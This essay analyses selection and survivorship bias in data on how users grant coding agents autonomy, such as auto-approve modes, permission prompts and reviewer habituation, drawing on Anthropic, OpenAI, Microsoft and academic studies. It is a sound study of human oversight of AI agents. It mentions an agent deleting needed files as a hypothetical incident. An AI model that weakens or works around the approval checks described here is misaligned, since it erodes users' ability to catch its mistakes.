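Some users in the logs did not choose auto mode themselves. Garner Health made it the default company-wide, including for people outside engineering who would probably never have typed a flag containing the word "dangerously". The company had given Claude Code to every department in February 2026 and encouraged employees to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. Vorwerck reports that the company's platform engineering manager and most of his colleagues now use the mode in every session.

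Employees enrolled by their employer should resemble the company's whole staff, in skill and attitude to risk, more closely than volunteers would. But the employer still chooses whether to enrol them, and employers that switch on an autonomous mode for everybody may have better safeguards than other employers, or more enthusiasm for AI. Garner, for example, had standardised its workflows and collected its own telemetry, which its manager said gave the company confidence in the rollout.

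A push from management can also change the user base quickly. In early April 2026, Codex produced about 20% of the output tokens in OpenAI's later-adopting departments, such as legal and recruiting, and within a month it produced about 75%. Johnston and colleagues note that the period coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Lawyers who started using an agent that month are weak evidence of which lawyers would choose one unprompted, but for the same reason they may be more representative of lawyers in general.

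### Who gets into the data

Consent requirements exclude some users before the analysis begins. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received aggregate results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), these came only from people on consumer plans who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, which left out most employees whose company manages their account. The analysis tool also drops any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, so rare kinds of user are the most likely to be excluded.

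OpenAI applied a similar filter when it estimated the difficulty of people's requests to Codex. The estimated share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Johnston and colleagues based this estimate on a random 0.1% of individual accounts that had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Because the sample was random, it is representative of those accounts, but not of people who refused to allow training or of organisations.

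People who share their data may also be more willing to let an agent act alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most privacy-conscious participants were the most likely to refuse data requests permanently. If the same reluctance leads people both to withhold their data and to keep permission prompts on, then counting only users who consent to share data excludes cautious users disproportionately, and the autonomy figures are too high. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the available data omits sessions from users who refused.

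Leaving out non-interactive runs has the opposite effect. Scripted jobs run unattended, so a study that excludes them understates how much agent work happens without a person present. Anthropic's expertise study covers only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with Claude, and the company acknowledges that the excluded usage is a substantial share of activity. Its count of sessions that start in bypass mode is also limited to interactive use. Such figures may still be quite accurate for people who work with an agent interactively.

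Public datasets let outsiders check the companies' figures, but they are also biased. Anthropic notes that public collections of AI conversations lean towards casual use. Its partners in the pilot tested their research questions on one such collection, WildChat, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

The *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) overrepresents committed users. It holds almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. To be included, developers had to install Entire.io, a tool that records their sessions with coding agents, and publish the logs alongside their code. Few people work that openly, and Baumann and colleagues describe their subjects as early adopters who may not resemble other users. Developers who work on confidential company code are almost entirely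 absent.

Even so, the longest turns are similar in length to those in Anthropic's telemetry. Among the Claude Code sessions in the dataset, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was 55 minutes, compared with over 45 minutes in Anthropic's February study. The median was about 20 seconds, compared with Anthropic's 45 seconds. Anthropic's figures ended in January 2026 and the new dataset runs from February to September, so newer models may explain some of the longer tail. Long turns are evidently not just a result of how one company counts them. But both sources could overrepresent heavy users, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about other users.

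The volunteers in *SWE-chat* seem to pay attention to the agent's work, since they interrupted or corrected it after about half of their prompts. When Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's behaviour, the most common type was someone with a stable goal who meticulously corrected the agent's work. This type was the most common even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Developers willing to publish their logs may be unusually particular about their code, so other people might correct an agent less.

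The dataset may also underrepresent failed sessions. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated how that average would change if some abandoned sessions had never been captured and each scored zero. It would fall to 65.9 if the missing sessions made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

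## Which tasks do users hand over?

In the invented example, users kept most of their hard tasks out of the autonomous mode, which inflated the success rate about as much as the surplus of experts did. But the example assumed that users prefer to hand over easy tasks. If experts and non-experts had each opted in at the same overall rates, but with their preferences for easy and hard tasks reversed, the logged success rate would be 55% instead of 79%, close to the true 56%. The surplus of hard tasks would nearly cancel out the effect of the surplus of experts.

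### A rule for switching the mode on

A sensible user switches the mode on when the attention it saves is worth more than the expected cost of the errors she will fail to notice:

n × c > m × u × L

On the left, n is the number of prompts that the mode removes and c is the burden of answering one. On the right, m is the expected number of damaging mistakes, u is the share of those mistakes that she would have stopped at a prompt but won't otherwise notice in time, and L is the loss from each.

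Suppose a library upgrade involves 40 approval prompts that take 15 seconds each, so autonomous mode would save a developer ten minutes. The agent makes 0.1 damaging mistakes per upgrade on average, the project's tests catch half of them, and each one they miss takes two hours to repair. The expected loss is six minutes (0.1 × 0.5 × 120), so the developer should switch the mode on. Without the tests, the expected loss would be 12 minutes and she should keep the prompts. She should also keep them, even with the tests, if a missed mistake would damage a live database and take twenty hours to repair.

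Length alone makes no difference in this model. An upgrade with twice as many steps and the same error rate per step doubles both the time saved on prompts and the time lost to mistakes. If the longer task is also harder, and the agent makes twice as many mistakes per step, the mode saves 20 minutes but loses 24, so the prompts should stay on. But long tasks can also make each prompt take more of the developer's time, because she has to stay at her desk or keep returning to it. At 20 seconds per prompt, the saving rises to almost 27 minutes, and the mode is worth using again. The rule therefore favours handing over tasks where mistakes are minor, reversible or easy to detect, but it doesn't determine whether users hand over easy tasks or hard ones.

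A user who barely reads the prompts also loses little by turning them off, because u includes only mistakes she would have stopped. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so u may be small on every task for many people.

### Complex tasks with fewer people involved

Anthropic's February study is the main evidence that people supervise complex work less. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions taken by agents that customers build on its models through its public API. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on minimally complex tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

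Anthropic offers two likely explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which corresponds to a large n in the rule. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may also account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. In that case, part of the 20-point gap comes from user selection rather than task selection. Anthropic can't separate the two effects because it can't measure how long API users have been using its models.

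Claude labeled calls for both complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. Both percentages are therefore upper limits. If this error were equally common at every level of complexity, the true gap would be larger than 20 points. For example, if Claude mislabeled 30% of the calls that had no human, the true figures would be about 81% and 53%. But the errors may not be evenly spread. Anthropic's example of a confusing case is an agent that moderates a message from a user who isn't steering the agent. Moderating a message is probably a simple task, so errors of this kind could account for some of the gap.

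API traffic also doesn't show whether users switched on an autonomous mode. The company that builds a product on the API decides whether its agent asks for approval, and the product's users may have no such setting. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions or see whether someone reviews the results later. Its labels don't separate ordinary work from evaluations, in which a developer tests a model on set problems. Evaluations often use difficult problems and run unattended, so they could lower the figure for complex tasks even if no user had delegated anything.

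In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, however, users interrupted Claude more often as tasks became more complex. Claude's requests for clarification rose faster, to more than twice their rate on the simplest tasks. Users may approve fewer individual steps on complex work but get involved more often in deciding what the agent should do.

### The jobs that background agents get

Assigning a job to a background agent is closer to a recorded decision to delegate. With GitHub Copilot's coding agent, a project's maintainers assign it an issue, such as a bug report, and the agent writes the change and opens a pull request, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents up to June 2025 in a dataset called AIDev. For projects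 with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, they compared the agents' work with other pull requests from the same projects:

| Type of work | Human | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 29.4% | 28.4% | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| Bug fixes | 26.9% | 27.2% | 27.4% | 42.2% |
| Documentation | 7.8% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Tests | 2.8% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Chores and build configuration | 22.1% | 4.2% | 8.1% | 5.3% |

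Codex received far more documentation and testing work than people did, which fits the idea that users delegate safe jobs. The pattern is much weaker for Copilot and Devin, which are better evidence about background work. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), these two open pull requests through their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer may have watched the whole Claude Code session that produced a pull request.

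Features and fixes made up 72% of Copilot's pull requests and 63% of Devin's, compared with 56% of the human ones. All three agents did much less routine maintenance than the human group. That group included every pull request that the five agents had not written, so automatic updates from older bots may inflate its share of maintenance. Even so, the table gives little reason to think that people reserve dull jobs for agents.

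Handing over more documentation raises an agent's average success rate, but only slightly. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, studied 33,596 AIDev pull requests up to August 2025. For all five agents, projects accepted documentation more often than features or bug fixes. Codex's acceptance rates were 92% for documentation and 81% for features, and Copilot's were 61% and 38%. Documentation's share of Codex's work is 13.5 percentage points higher than its share of human work. Moving that much work from features to documentation would raise the overall acceptance rate by about 1.5 points at Codex's rates and 3 points at Copilot's. A larger bias would have to come from choices within a category, such as giving the agent the simple bugs and keeping the obscure ones.

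Accepted pull requests may also have had little scrutiny. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of them. Codex accounts for almost two-thirds of their sample, so totals across all agents mostly describe Codex. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which uses a later release of AIDev, warns that patterns in the combined data can differ from those for individual agents.

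The size of code changes might reveal some of the selection within task categories, but studies disagree on whether agents' changes are smaller than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that agents' pull requests are smaller and more localised than human ones. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. The median change was 93 lines when an agent had contributed and 52 when only people had, although both groups changed a median of three Java files. Agents may write more code for the same job, so line counts are a poor measure of difficulty. Still, projects merge larger changes less often for every agent, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). If users tend to hand over small jobs, the acceptance rate will overestimate how often projects would accept larger ones.

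Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.9% for the agent's pull requests, compared with 87.1% for those of Microsoft staff. The Microsoft team warns that it deliberately chose which tasks to assign, that its choices changed over the ten months, and that the agent's tasks tended to be more bounded than the average human one. If bounded tasks are easier, the gap on equal tasks would be wider than 19 points. The choice of tasks could also change the agent's average considerably. A summary on daily.dev, a developer news site, gives success rates of 84.7% for cleaning up or removing code and 54.5% for improving performance.

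### Why software is a favourable domain

These comparisons are all between software tasks, but software suits delegation unusually well. A developer can run the program, compare the new code with the old and review the change before release. If a mistake gets through, she can often restore the previous version. Both u and L in the rule are therefore low for much of this work before anyone chooses a particular task.

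Claude Code is overwhelmingly a programming tool, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, although sampling by individual action inflates that share. Anthropic notes that in fields such as law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort and sometimes as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who must read every case an agent cites saves little time by letting it run for 45 minutes. Run lengths from programming therefore probably overestimate those in such fields, though not in every field outside software. In the API sample, agents that monitor computer systems or send meeting reminders scored among the highest for autonomy.

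Programmers can also trust tests too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Tests miss some mistakes, and an agent that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstanding of the task in them. Users may therefore be choosing tasks that only seem easy to check, and success rates could be too high if analysts count passing tests as success.

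### Easy, checkable or low-stakes?

Two surveys help explain why developers hand over some kinds of work and not others. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,535 written answers from 448 Microsoft developers by the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept. The odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security as for development work such as coding and fixing bugs. For design and planning, where the developers saw mistakes as hard to reverse, the odds were 0.42 times as high as for development work. The developers were describing what they wanted from AI over the next few years, not what they had already allowed.

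*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 203 users of coding agents about how much autonomy they gave. About half reported high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but only 39% did for security and compliance and 34% for planning. The Microsoft survey combined testing and security, which differ here by 14 percentage points. Security flaws are often both hard to detect and expensive, so it is difficult to tell which of the two makes users reluctant to hand over security work.

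The surveys don't suggest that developers delegate mainly easy work. In the Microsoft survey, developers were somewhat more willing to let AI decide without their sign-off when a task was mentally demanding, although mental demand didn't predict the overall level of autonomy they accepted. Very easy tasks may never go to an agent, since 59% of the agent users said they worked without one when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier.

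There is more evidence that users hand over low-stakes tasks, but it is mixed. Of the agent users, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Yet the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. They may rely on later checks, or they may be as tired of prompts as everyone else. In the API sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That would be evidence of selection only if irreversible actions made up a higher share of the work people kept for themselves, which Anthropic didn't measure. Anthropic has also suggested that the longest turns became shorter after mid-January partly because users returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work, which would fit a preference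 for handing over low-stakes tasks.

The type of task may also matter less than the person. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy that Wu, Wermke and colleagues measured, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and any differences in which activities individual developers trust agents with. The survey didn't measure choices within an activity, such as which bug to hand over. In the Microsoft survey, developers who reported a higher tolerance for risk were more willing to let AI decide without sign-off, which gives some support to the idea that bold users opt in more.

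The tasks users hand over therefore seem to be bounded ones in which somebody will catch a mistake or the mistake will do little harm. "Easy" is the least convincing description of them. How far the figures apply depends on whether users care more about being able to check the work or about low stakes. If they mainly want work they can check, figures from programming could still hold for important software with good tests, but not for legal research. If they mainly want low stakes, the figures could fail even for well-tested software once it controls something valuable.

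Researchers could start to separate the effect of a project's importance from the effect of its tests by using the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, because anyone can inspect each session's repository. Among projects of similar importance, they could compare how long developers let the agent run when there is a thorough test suite and when there is none.

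## Do users grant more autonomy with experience, or do the cautious leave?

What people hand over to an agent may also depend on how long they have used it. Anthropic reported in February that auto-approve use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by session 750. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Both measures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

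Each point on the curves is an average over the users who had got that far, and the people at session 750 are only some of those who were once at session 10. The auto-approve share could rise because individual users become less cautious with practice, because cautious users leave, or because people who joined earlier were different from the start. The curves look like the first case, and Wu and colleagues cite them as evidence that "approval habits also change with experience". A manager could use them to predict what today's newcomers are likely to do next year only if that explanation is right.

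### The case for growing trust

Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily. It sees the interruptions as part of the same change, because newcomers approve each action in advance and so seldom need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

A gradual curve is weak evidence of gradually growing trust. Suppose a fifth of users auto-approve from the start, and everyone else has a 1 in 2,500 chance in each session of losing patience and switching the approval prompts off for good. By session 750, about 41% of users would be auto-approving. Nobody's trust would have grown, and each user would have switched at most once, but the average would rise smoothly because people switch at different times. Anthropic also smoothed the published line with local regression, which estimates each point from its neighbours and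 would round off any sharp steps.

Anthropic cautions that part of the rise may come from people who always wanted Claude to work more independently but took a while to switch from the old default of manual approval. This probably explains the early part of the curve better than the late part, since few people need hundreds of sessions to find a setting.

The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still watch the agent, but it has other possible causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some users also interrupt out of impatience. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users who already had enough help to carry on alone.

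The permission mode could also affect interruptions, because a user in Manual mode can refuse a prompt instead of interrupting a turn. If the mode alone explained the published figures, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in Manual mode and 21% under auto-approve, assuming all sessions have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the users or their tasks probably differ as well.

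### How the curve could rise with nobody changing

Imagine two types of user whose habits never change. Type A auto-approves 60% of sessions and type B 10%. Newcomers are 20% type A and 80% type B, and 30% of type A but only 5% of type B ever reach session 750. For 1,000 newcomers, that gives:

| Type | Sessions auto-approved | Newcomers | Users who reach session 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 60 |
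| B | 10% | 800 | 40 |
| Average or total | 20% for newcomers, 40% at session 750 | 1,000 | 100 |

The newcomers' rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. At session 750, type A makes up 60% of the remaining users, so the rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%, twice as high even though no user has changed habits. The same two types can also reproduce the rise in interruptions. If type A interrupts 13% of turns and type B 3%, the average rises from 5% to 9%.

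This invented example shows that survivorship bias could produce the curve, not that it did. It also relies on a large difference between the types. If type A makes up a share p of newcomers and is r times as likely as type B to reach session 750, its share of the users who get there is

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.2 and r is 6. If r were 2, type A would be a third of the survivors and the auto-approve rate would rise only to about 27%, so other causes would have to explain most of the increase. A smaller r is enough if the types differ more in how often they auto-approve. In the extreme case, where a fifth of newcomers always auto-approve and the rest never do, r would have to be about 2.7. That is the minimum for any mix of users whose behavior doesn't change, so if survivorship explains the whole rise from 20% to 40%, some kinds of user must be at least about 2.7 times as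 likely as others to reach 750 sessions.

Users seem to differ in the way the example assumes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained more than a quarter of the variation in the autonomy they gave. But each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether those differences last.

Survivorship could also bias the published curve downward, because a user whose agent wrecks a project while the prompts are off may give up on the product. If type A were half as likely as type B to reach session 750, the auto-approve rate among users whose habits never changed would fall to about 16%. The curve would then understate how much the remaining users had loosened their supervision.

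### Who can reach 750 sessions?

A sixfold difference is more plausible because the users at the right-hand end of the curve are very heavy users. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, 152 days after the sign-up cut-off. Even someone who joined on the first eligible day would have had to average about five sessions a day, or seven per working day, to reach 750 by then.

That pace is demanding but possible. In its June study of expertise, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, enough for 35 sessions of about 35 minutes each. But a developer who had happily run one session a day since September would have reached only about 150, so she would be missing from the right-hand end of the curve even though she still used the product. The type B users who never reach session 750 could include many like her.

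Auto-approve could even be a cause of high session counts. A developer who runs several sessions at once builds up her total quickly, and she has a good reason to turn off approval prompts, because answering them in every session is hard work. She may have worked this way since her first week.

The short window also allows a cohort effect. An account opened on 1 January would have needed more than 15 sessions a day to reach 750 by publication, so nearly all the users with the most sessions joined in the autumn. Those with few sessions include people who joined in the winter, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the autumn joiners were keener on autonomy from the start, the curve would rise for that reason alone. The September cut-off limits the problem by removing everyone who joined earlier.

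More developers began using coding agents around this time. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% did so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Adopting agents later doesn't prove that the newer users were more careful with permissions.

Anthropic uses the mix of users to explain other results in the same study. It argues that the median turn stayed short partly because inexperienced users kept joining, and that the longest turns may have become shorter after mid-January because the user base had grown and become more diverse. The same reasoning applies to the tenure curve, but Anthropic's discussion of that curve mentions only the default, not the users who left.

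Better models could also explain why experienced users grant more autonomy. Users at session 750 in January or February had Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, while those who joined in the autumn had run their first 50 sessions largely with older models. If people switched the prompts off because the new model was better, some of its effect would be wrongly attributed to experience. This bias is probably smaller than it would be for a single cohort, since people who joined in the winter had the newer model from the start.

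Finally, Anthropic measured the tenure of accounts, which can differ from how long a person has used the agent. A developer who switches from her own plan to her employer's may be counted as a new user but keep her old habits. Cases like this make new users appear to grant more autonomy than they do, so the measured increase in autonomy with experience is smaller than the real one.

### Who gives up?

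Evidence on who stops using coding agents is scarce. The closest is from the June study, in which Anthropic looked at sessions that had hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a visibly frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices also had more unsuccessful sessions overall, with about 23% not achieving even partial success, compared with 8–9% at intermediate level and above. If people leave after bad experiences, Claude Code would presumably lose novices fastest.

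But these users gave up on a single session and may have returned to Claude Code an hour later. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if Claude judged it a failure and it contained no new code. Some sessions are for planning or writing prose, though, where a lack of code doesn't mean the user gave up. And a novice at the task may have used Claude Code for months.

Departing novices would raise the auto-approve curve only if they also auto-approved less than other users. The study doesn't report whether they did, and they could plausibly have auto-approved more, because someone who can't judge a shell command gains little from being asked to approve it. The abandonment figures make it plausible that people leave selectively, but they are poor evidence that it is the cautious users who leave.

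### What happens when the same people are followed?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The rise can't be due to cautious reviewers leaving, because every reviewer appears in both halves.

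Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each reviewer to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers and with the date for 46%, which favours experience as the explanation. This separation is fragile, however, because each reviewer's experience increases as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews to analyse.

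Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became more approving out of habit more than earned trust. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last, and the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code needs fewer comments, and all the agents received updates during 2025. Without a measure of code quality, the researchers can't rule out that reviewers were responding sensibly to better code.

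This is good evidence that some people relax with practice, and it makes a completely flat curve hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence about how far they relax on permissions, because approving finished code is different from letting an agent run commands without asking, and the sample leaves out anyone who stopped before a tenth review. More than a quarter of the reviewers became stricter, so even a real average increase doesn't describe everyone who stays.

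Anthropic's employees offer another partial check, since they are less likely than customers to stop using Claude Code when it disappoints them. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per employee session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Selective departure probably doesn't explain this change, but better models or new hires might. The decline is slightly at odds with the customer data, in which interruptions increase with tenure. The two results can both be true because the employee figure counts interventions per session, while the customer figure is the share of turns that users interrupt.

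### Experienced chat users delegate less

The Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) used a sample of conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for the chat service Claude.ai at least six months earlier with all other users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful more often. The gap was about five percentage points overall and three when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task. It was four when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

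Anthropic considers three explanations. People may learn to get better results from Claude through practice. Early adopters may have been more technical than later ones (a cohort effect). Or the people who stayed may have tasks that suit Claude especially well, since the sample contains nobody who signed up a year earlier and then stopped. Anthropic argues that its controls rule out simple versions of the last two, such as longer-standing users bringing different kinds of task.

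The controls don't remove differences between people who bring the same task. Suppose Claude succeeds in 70% of conversations with half of the newcomers and in 50% with the other half, who ask for the same things but explain them badly. If the first group is 2.3 times as likely to stay for six months, the success rate among those who stay will be 64%, compared with 60% for newcomers, even if nobody learns anything.

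The report's findings on delegation show the opposite pattern to the Claude Code curve. People who had used chat longer were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several rounds, and much less likely to use a directive style, in which the user hands over a task and leaves Claude to complete it. Anthropic acknowledges that this goes against its earlier hypothesis that experienced users might automate more. If experience generally led people to trust AI, and trust led them to delegate, we would expect delegation to rise with experience in both products.

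The results differ partly because the two studies measure different things. A developer can auto-approve every command and still spend all afternoon discussing with Claude what it should build. The studies also define experience differently. Someone who signed up for Claude.ai a year ago counts as experienced even if they open it once a month, while the Claude Code curve is based on the number of sessions, so its most experienced users are the heaviest users.

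Users may also have divided their work between the products. Anthropic reports that coding tasks are moving from Claude.ai to more automated work through its API, where Claude Code accounts for a large share of traffic. If longer-standing users were quicker to move the tasks they were happy to delegate, their remaining chats would be mostly conversational. They would then seem to delegate less in one product and more in the other, even if each person's overall willingness to delegate had not changed.

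An influx of newcomers can raise or lower average autonomy, depending on the product. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the autonomy that people gave Claude in chat increased slightly while more casual users were signing up. In Claude Code, where newcomers auto-approve less, a similar influx would lower the average.

### Which data would settle it?

The simplest test is to check how often users who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50. If they auto-approved about 20% of those early sessions, they later began to auto-approve more. If the share was already about 40%, as it would be in the two-type example, the curve rises because cautious users were less likely to reach 750 sessions. A figure in between would show roughly how much each effect contributes. Anthropic should be able to do this, because it can link a user's requests across Claude Code sessions, but its February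 article shows only curves that pool all users.

Looking at each user's history would then help to separate the different kinds of change:

| Cause of the rise | One user's auto-approve rate over time | Early rate of users who later reach 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust grows with use | Climbs over many sessions | About 20% |
| Users get round to changing the default | Jumps once, probably early | About 20% |
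| People trust newer models more | Climbs around the same dates for everyone | About 20% |
| Cautious users leave or run few sessions | Stays flat | About 40% |
| Earlier joiners were bolder | Stays flat | About 40%, and similar for other early joiners |

Following a fixed panel of accounts from their first session to an agreed date would show how these causes combine, provided the calculation includes the people who leave. A panel of only those who stay to the end can show how they changed, but not whether the others would have changed in the same way.

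Exit rates would show whether cautious users leave more often. Among users with, say, 50 sessions each, analysts could compare the share who run no session in the next two months between those with auto-approve on and those with it off. They could make the same comparison after an incident, such as an agent deleting needed files. A user may respond to such an incident by restoring the prompts or by quitting, and a tenure curve records only the first response as greater caution. Analysts would also need to check whether users who appear to have quit had moved to another account.

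Anthropic can now test this further, because new users on most plans have started in auto mode since it changed the default in August 2026. If the old curve mainly reflected how long people took to change the default, new users should use autonomous modes at a high rate from the start and continue to do so. If users need time to build trust, many should turn the prompts back on early and turn them off again later. The comparison would be imperfect because auto mode has tighter safeguards than the old bypass setting.

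Outside researchers can't yet run any of these tests on Anthropic's data. In the pilot that gave METR access to Claude Code records, Anthropic drew a separate random sample and time window for each study. METR's window covered the weeks before and after a model release, so METR can compare the two groups of conversations but can't follow one user from the first group into the second. Anthropic's privacy analysis relies partly on this separation, and the company would have to revise it to support research that tracks users over time. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme, although it found the pilot slow and resource-intensive.

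Anthropic could publish the average auto-approve rate in users' first 50 sessions, split by whether they were still active three months later. The two averages would identify nobody, and comparing them would show whether the users who left had been more cautious from the start. This may be enough for a first answer without following individuals.

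## Does comparing autonomous with supervised sessions show what the mode does?

Knowing who opts in, and for which tasks, is enough to describe how people use an autonomous mode. But a developer deciding whether to switch it on wants to know whether it would change her own results. Anthropic made claims about such effects when it announced the new default in August 2026. It reported that auto mode users shipped more work, that serious harm was rarer in their sessions, and that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

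The claims about output and harm compare people or sessions that used auto mode with others that didn't. Customers had to opt in at the time, so the groups may have differed before anyone switched the prompts off.

A comparison between modes involves two possible outcomes for each session. Let Y be the outcome in the autonomous mode, as before, and let Y₀ be the outcome that the same session would have under manual approval. A log records Y for sessions that opted in (S = 1) and Y₀ for the others (S = 0), but never both for one session. The difference between the two averages is

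E(Y | S = 1) − E(Y₀ | S = 0) = E(Y − Y₀ | S = 1) + [E(Y₀ | S = 1) − E(Y₀ | S = 0)]

The first term on the right is the effect of the mode on the sessions that used it. The term in brackets is the difference between the two groups of sessions that would remain if everyone had kept the prompts on. In the invented example of experts and non-experts, an analyst who compared the two groups directly would attribute a gain of 28 percentage points to the mode even if it had no effect.

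### Do auto mode users ship more because of the mode?

Among Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic. The announcement attributes the increase to removing the prompts, but it doesn't explain who the comparison group was, what period the figure covers or how Anthropic calculated it. For the whole 25% to be an effect of the mode, several things would have to be true:

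- Auto mode users would have shipped no more than the comparison group if they had stayed in Manual mode. Martin Emde, a Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed, had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, or roughly ten a day. Someone like him probably ships more than most of his colleagues in any mode.
- Both groups worked in the same months and with the same models. If Anthropic compared users with their own earlier output, better models could account for some of the increase.
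- Nothing else changed when people switched. Garner Health, for example, combined auto mode with a standard set of instructions that takes an agent from picking up a task to implementing it.
- Anthropic's definition of an auto mode user didn't favour people who use Claude Code heavily.
- A pull request contained the same amount of finished work in both groups. Otherwise, auto mode users could simply have split their work into smaller pieces, or opened more requests that nobody merged.

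The definition of a user can create a large gap by itself. Suppose anyone who runs at least one auto mode session in a month counts as an auto mode user, and each session has a 5% chance of using the mode. A developer with ten sessions has a 40% chance of counting as a user, and one with forty sessions has an 87% chance. If half of all developers run ten sessions and half run forty, and everyone ships one pull request per ten sessions, the auto mode users will ship twice as many pull requests as the others. The mode has no effect in this example, yet the gap is four times the size of the one Anthropic reported.

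Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The mode must cause some of that increase, because it removes prompts that would pause the work. But users may also have chosen the mode for tasks that would have needed few interruptions anyway, and longer uninterrupted runs don't necessarily produce more useful work.

### A better comparison at Microsoft

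In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tried to separate the effect of a tool from the effect of who chose to use it. They studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company began offering two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests over the following months than the researchers' model predicted they would have without it (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

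To make that prediction, Murphy-Hill and colleagues divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups. They modelled how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups over the previous 15 months, then projected that relationship forward. This removes the effects of anything that affected everyone at Microsoft, such as holidays, and any stable difference in productivity between adopters and the rest. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, before the real one, and found a change of −1.1%. The interval ran from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the check could have missed a bias of several points.

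In the study, engineers who had created at least two pull requests per week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none. Among those who tried it, the busiest engineers had 31% higher odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days. Comparing users with non-users after the rollout would therefore have counted some of the users' earlier productivity as a benefit of the tool.

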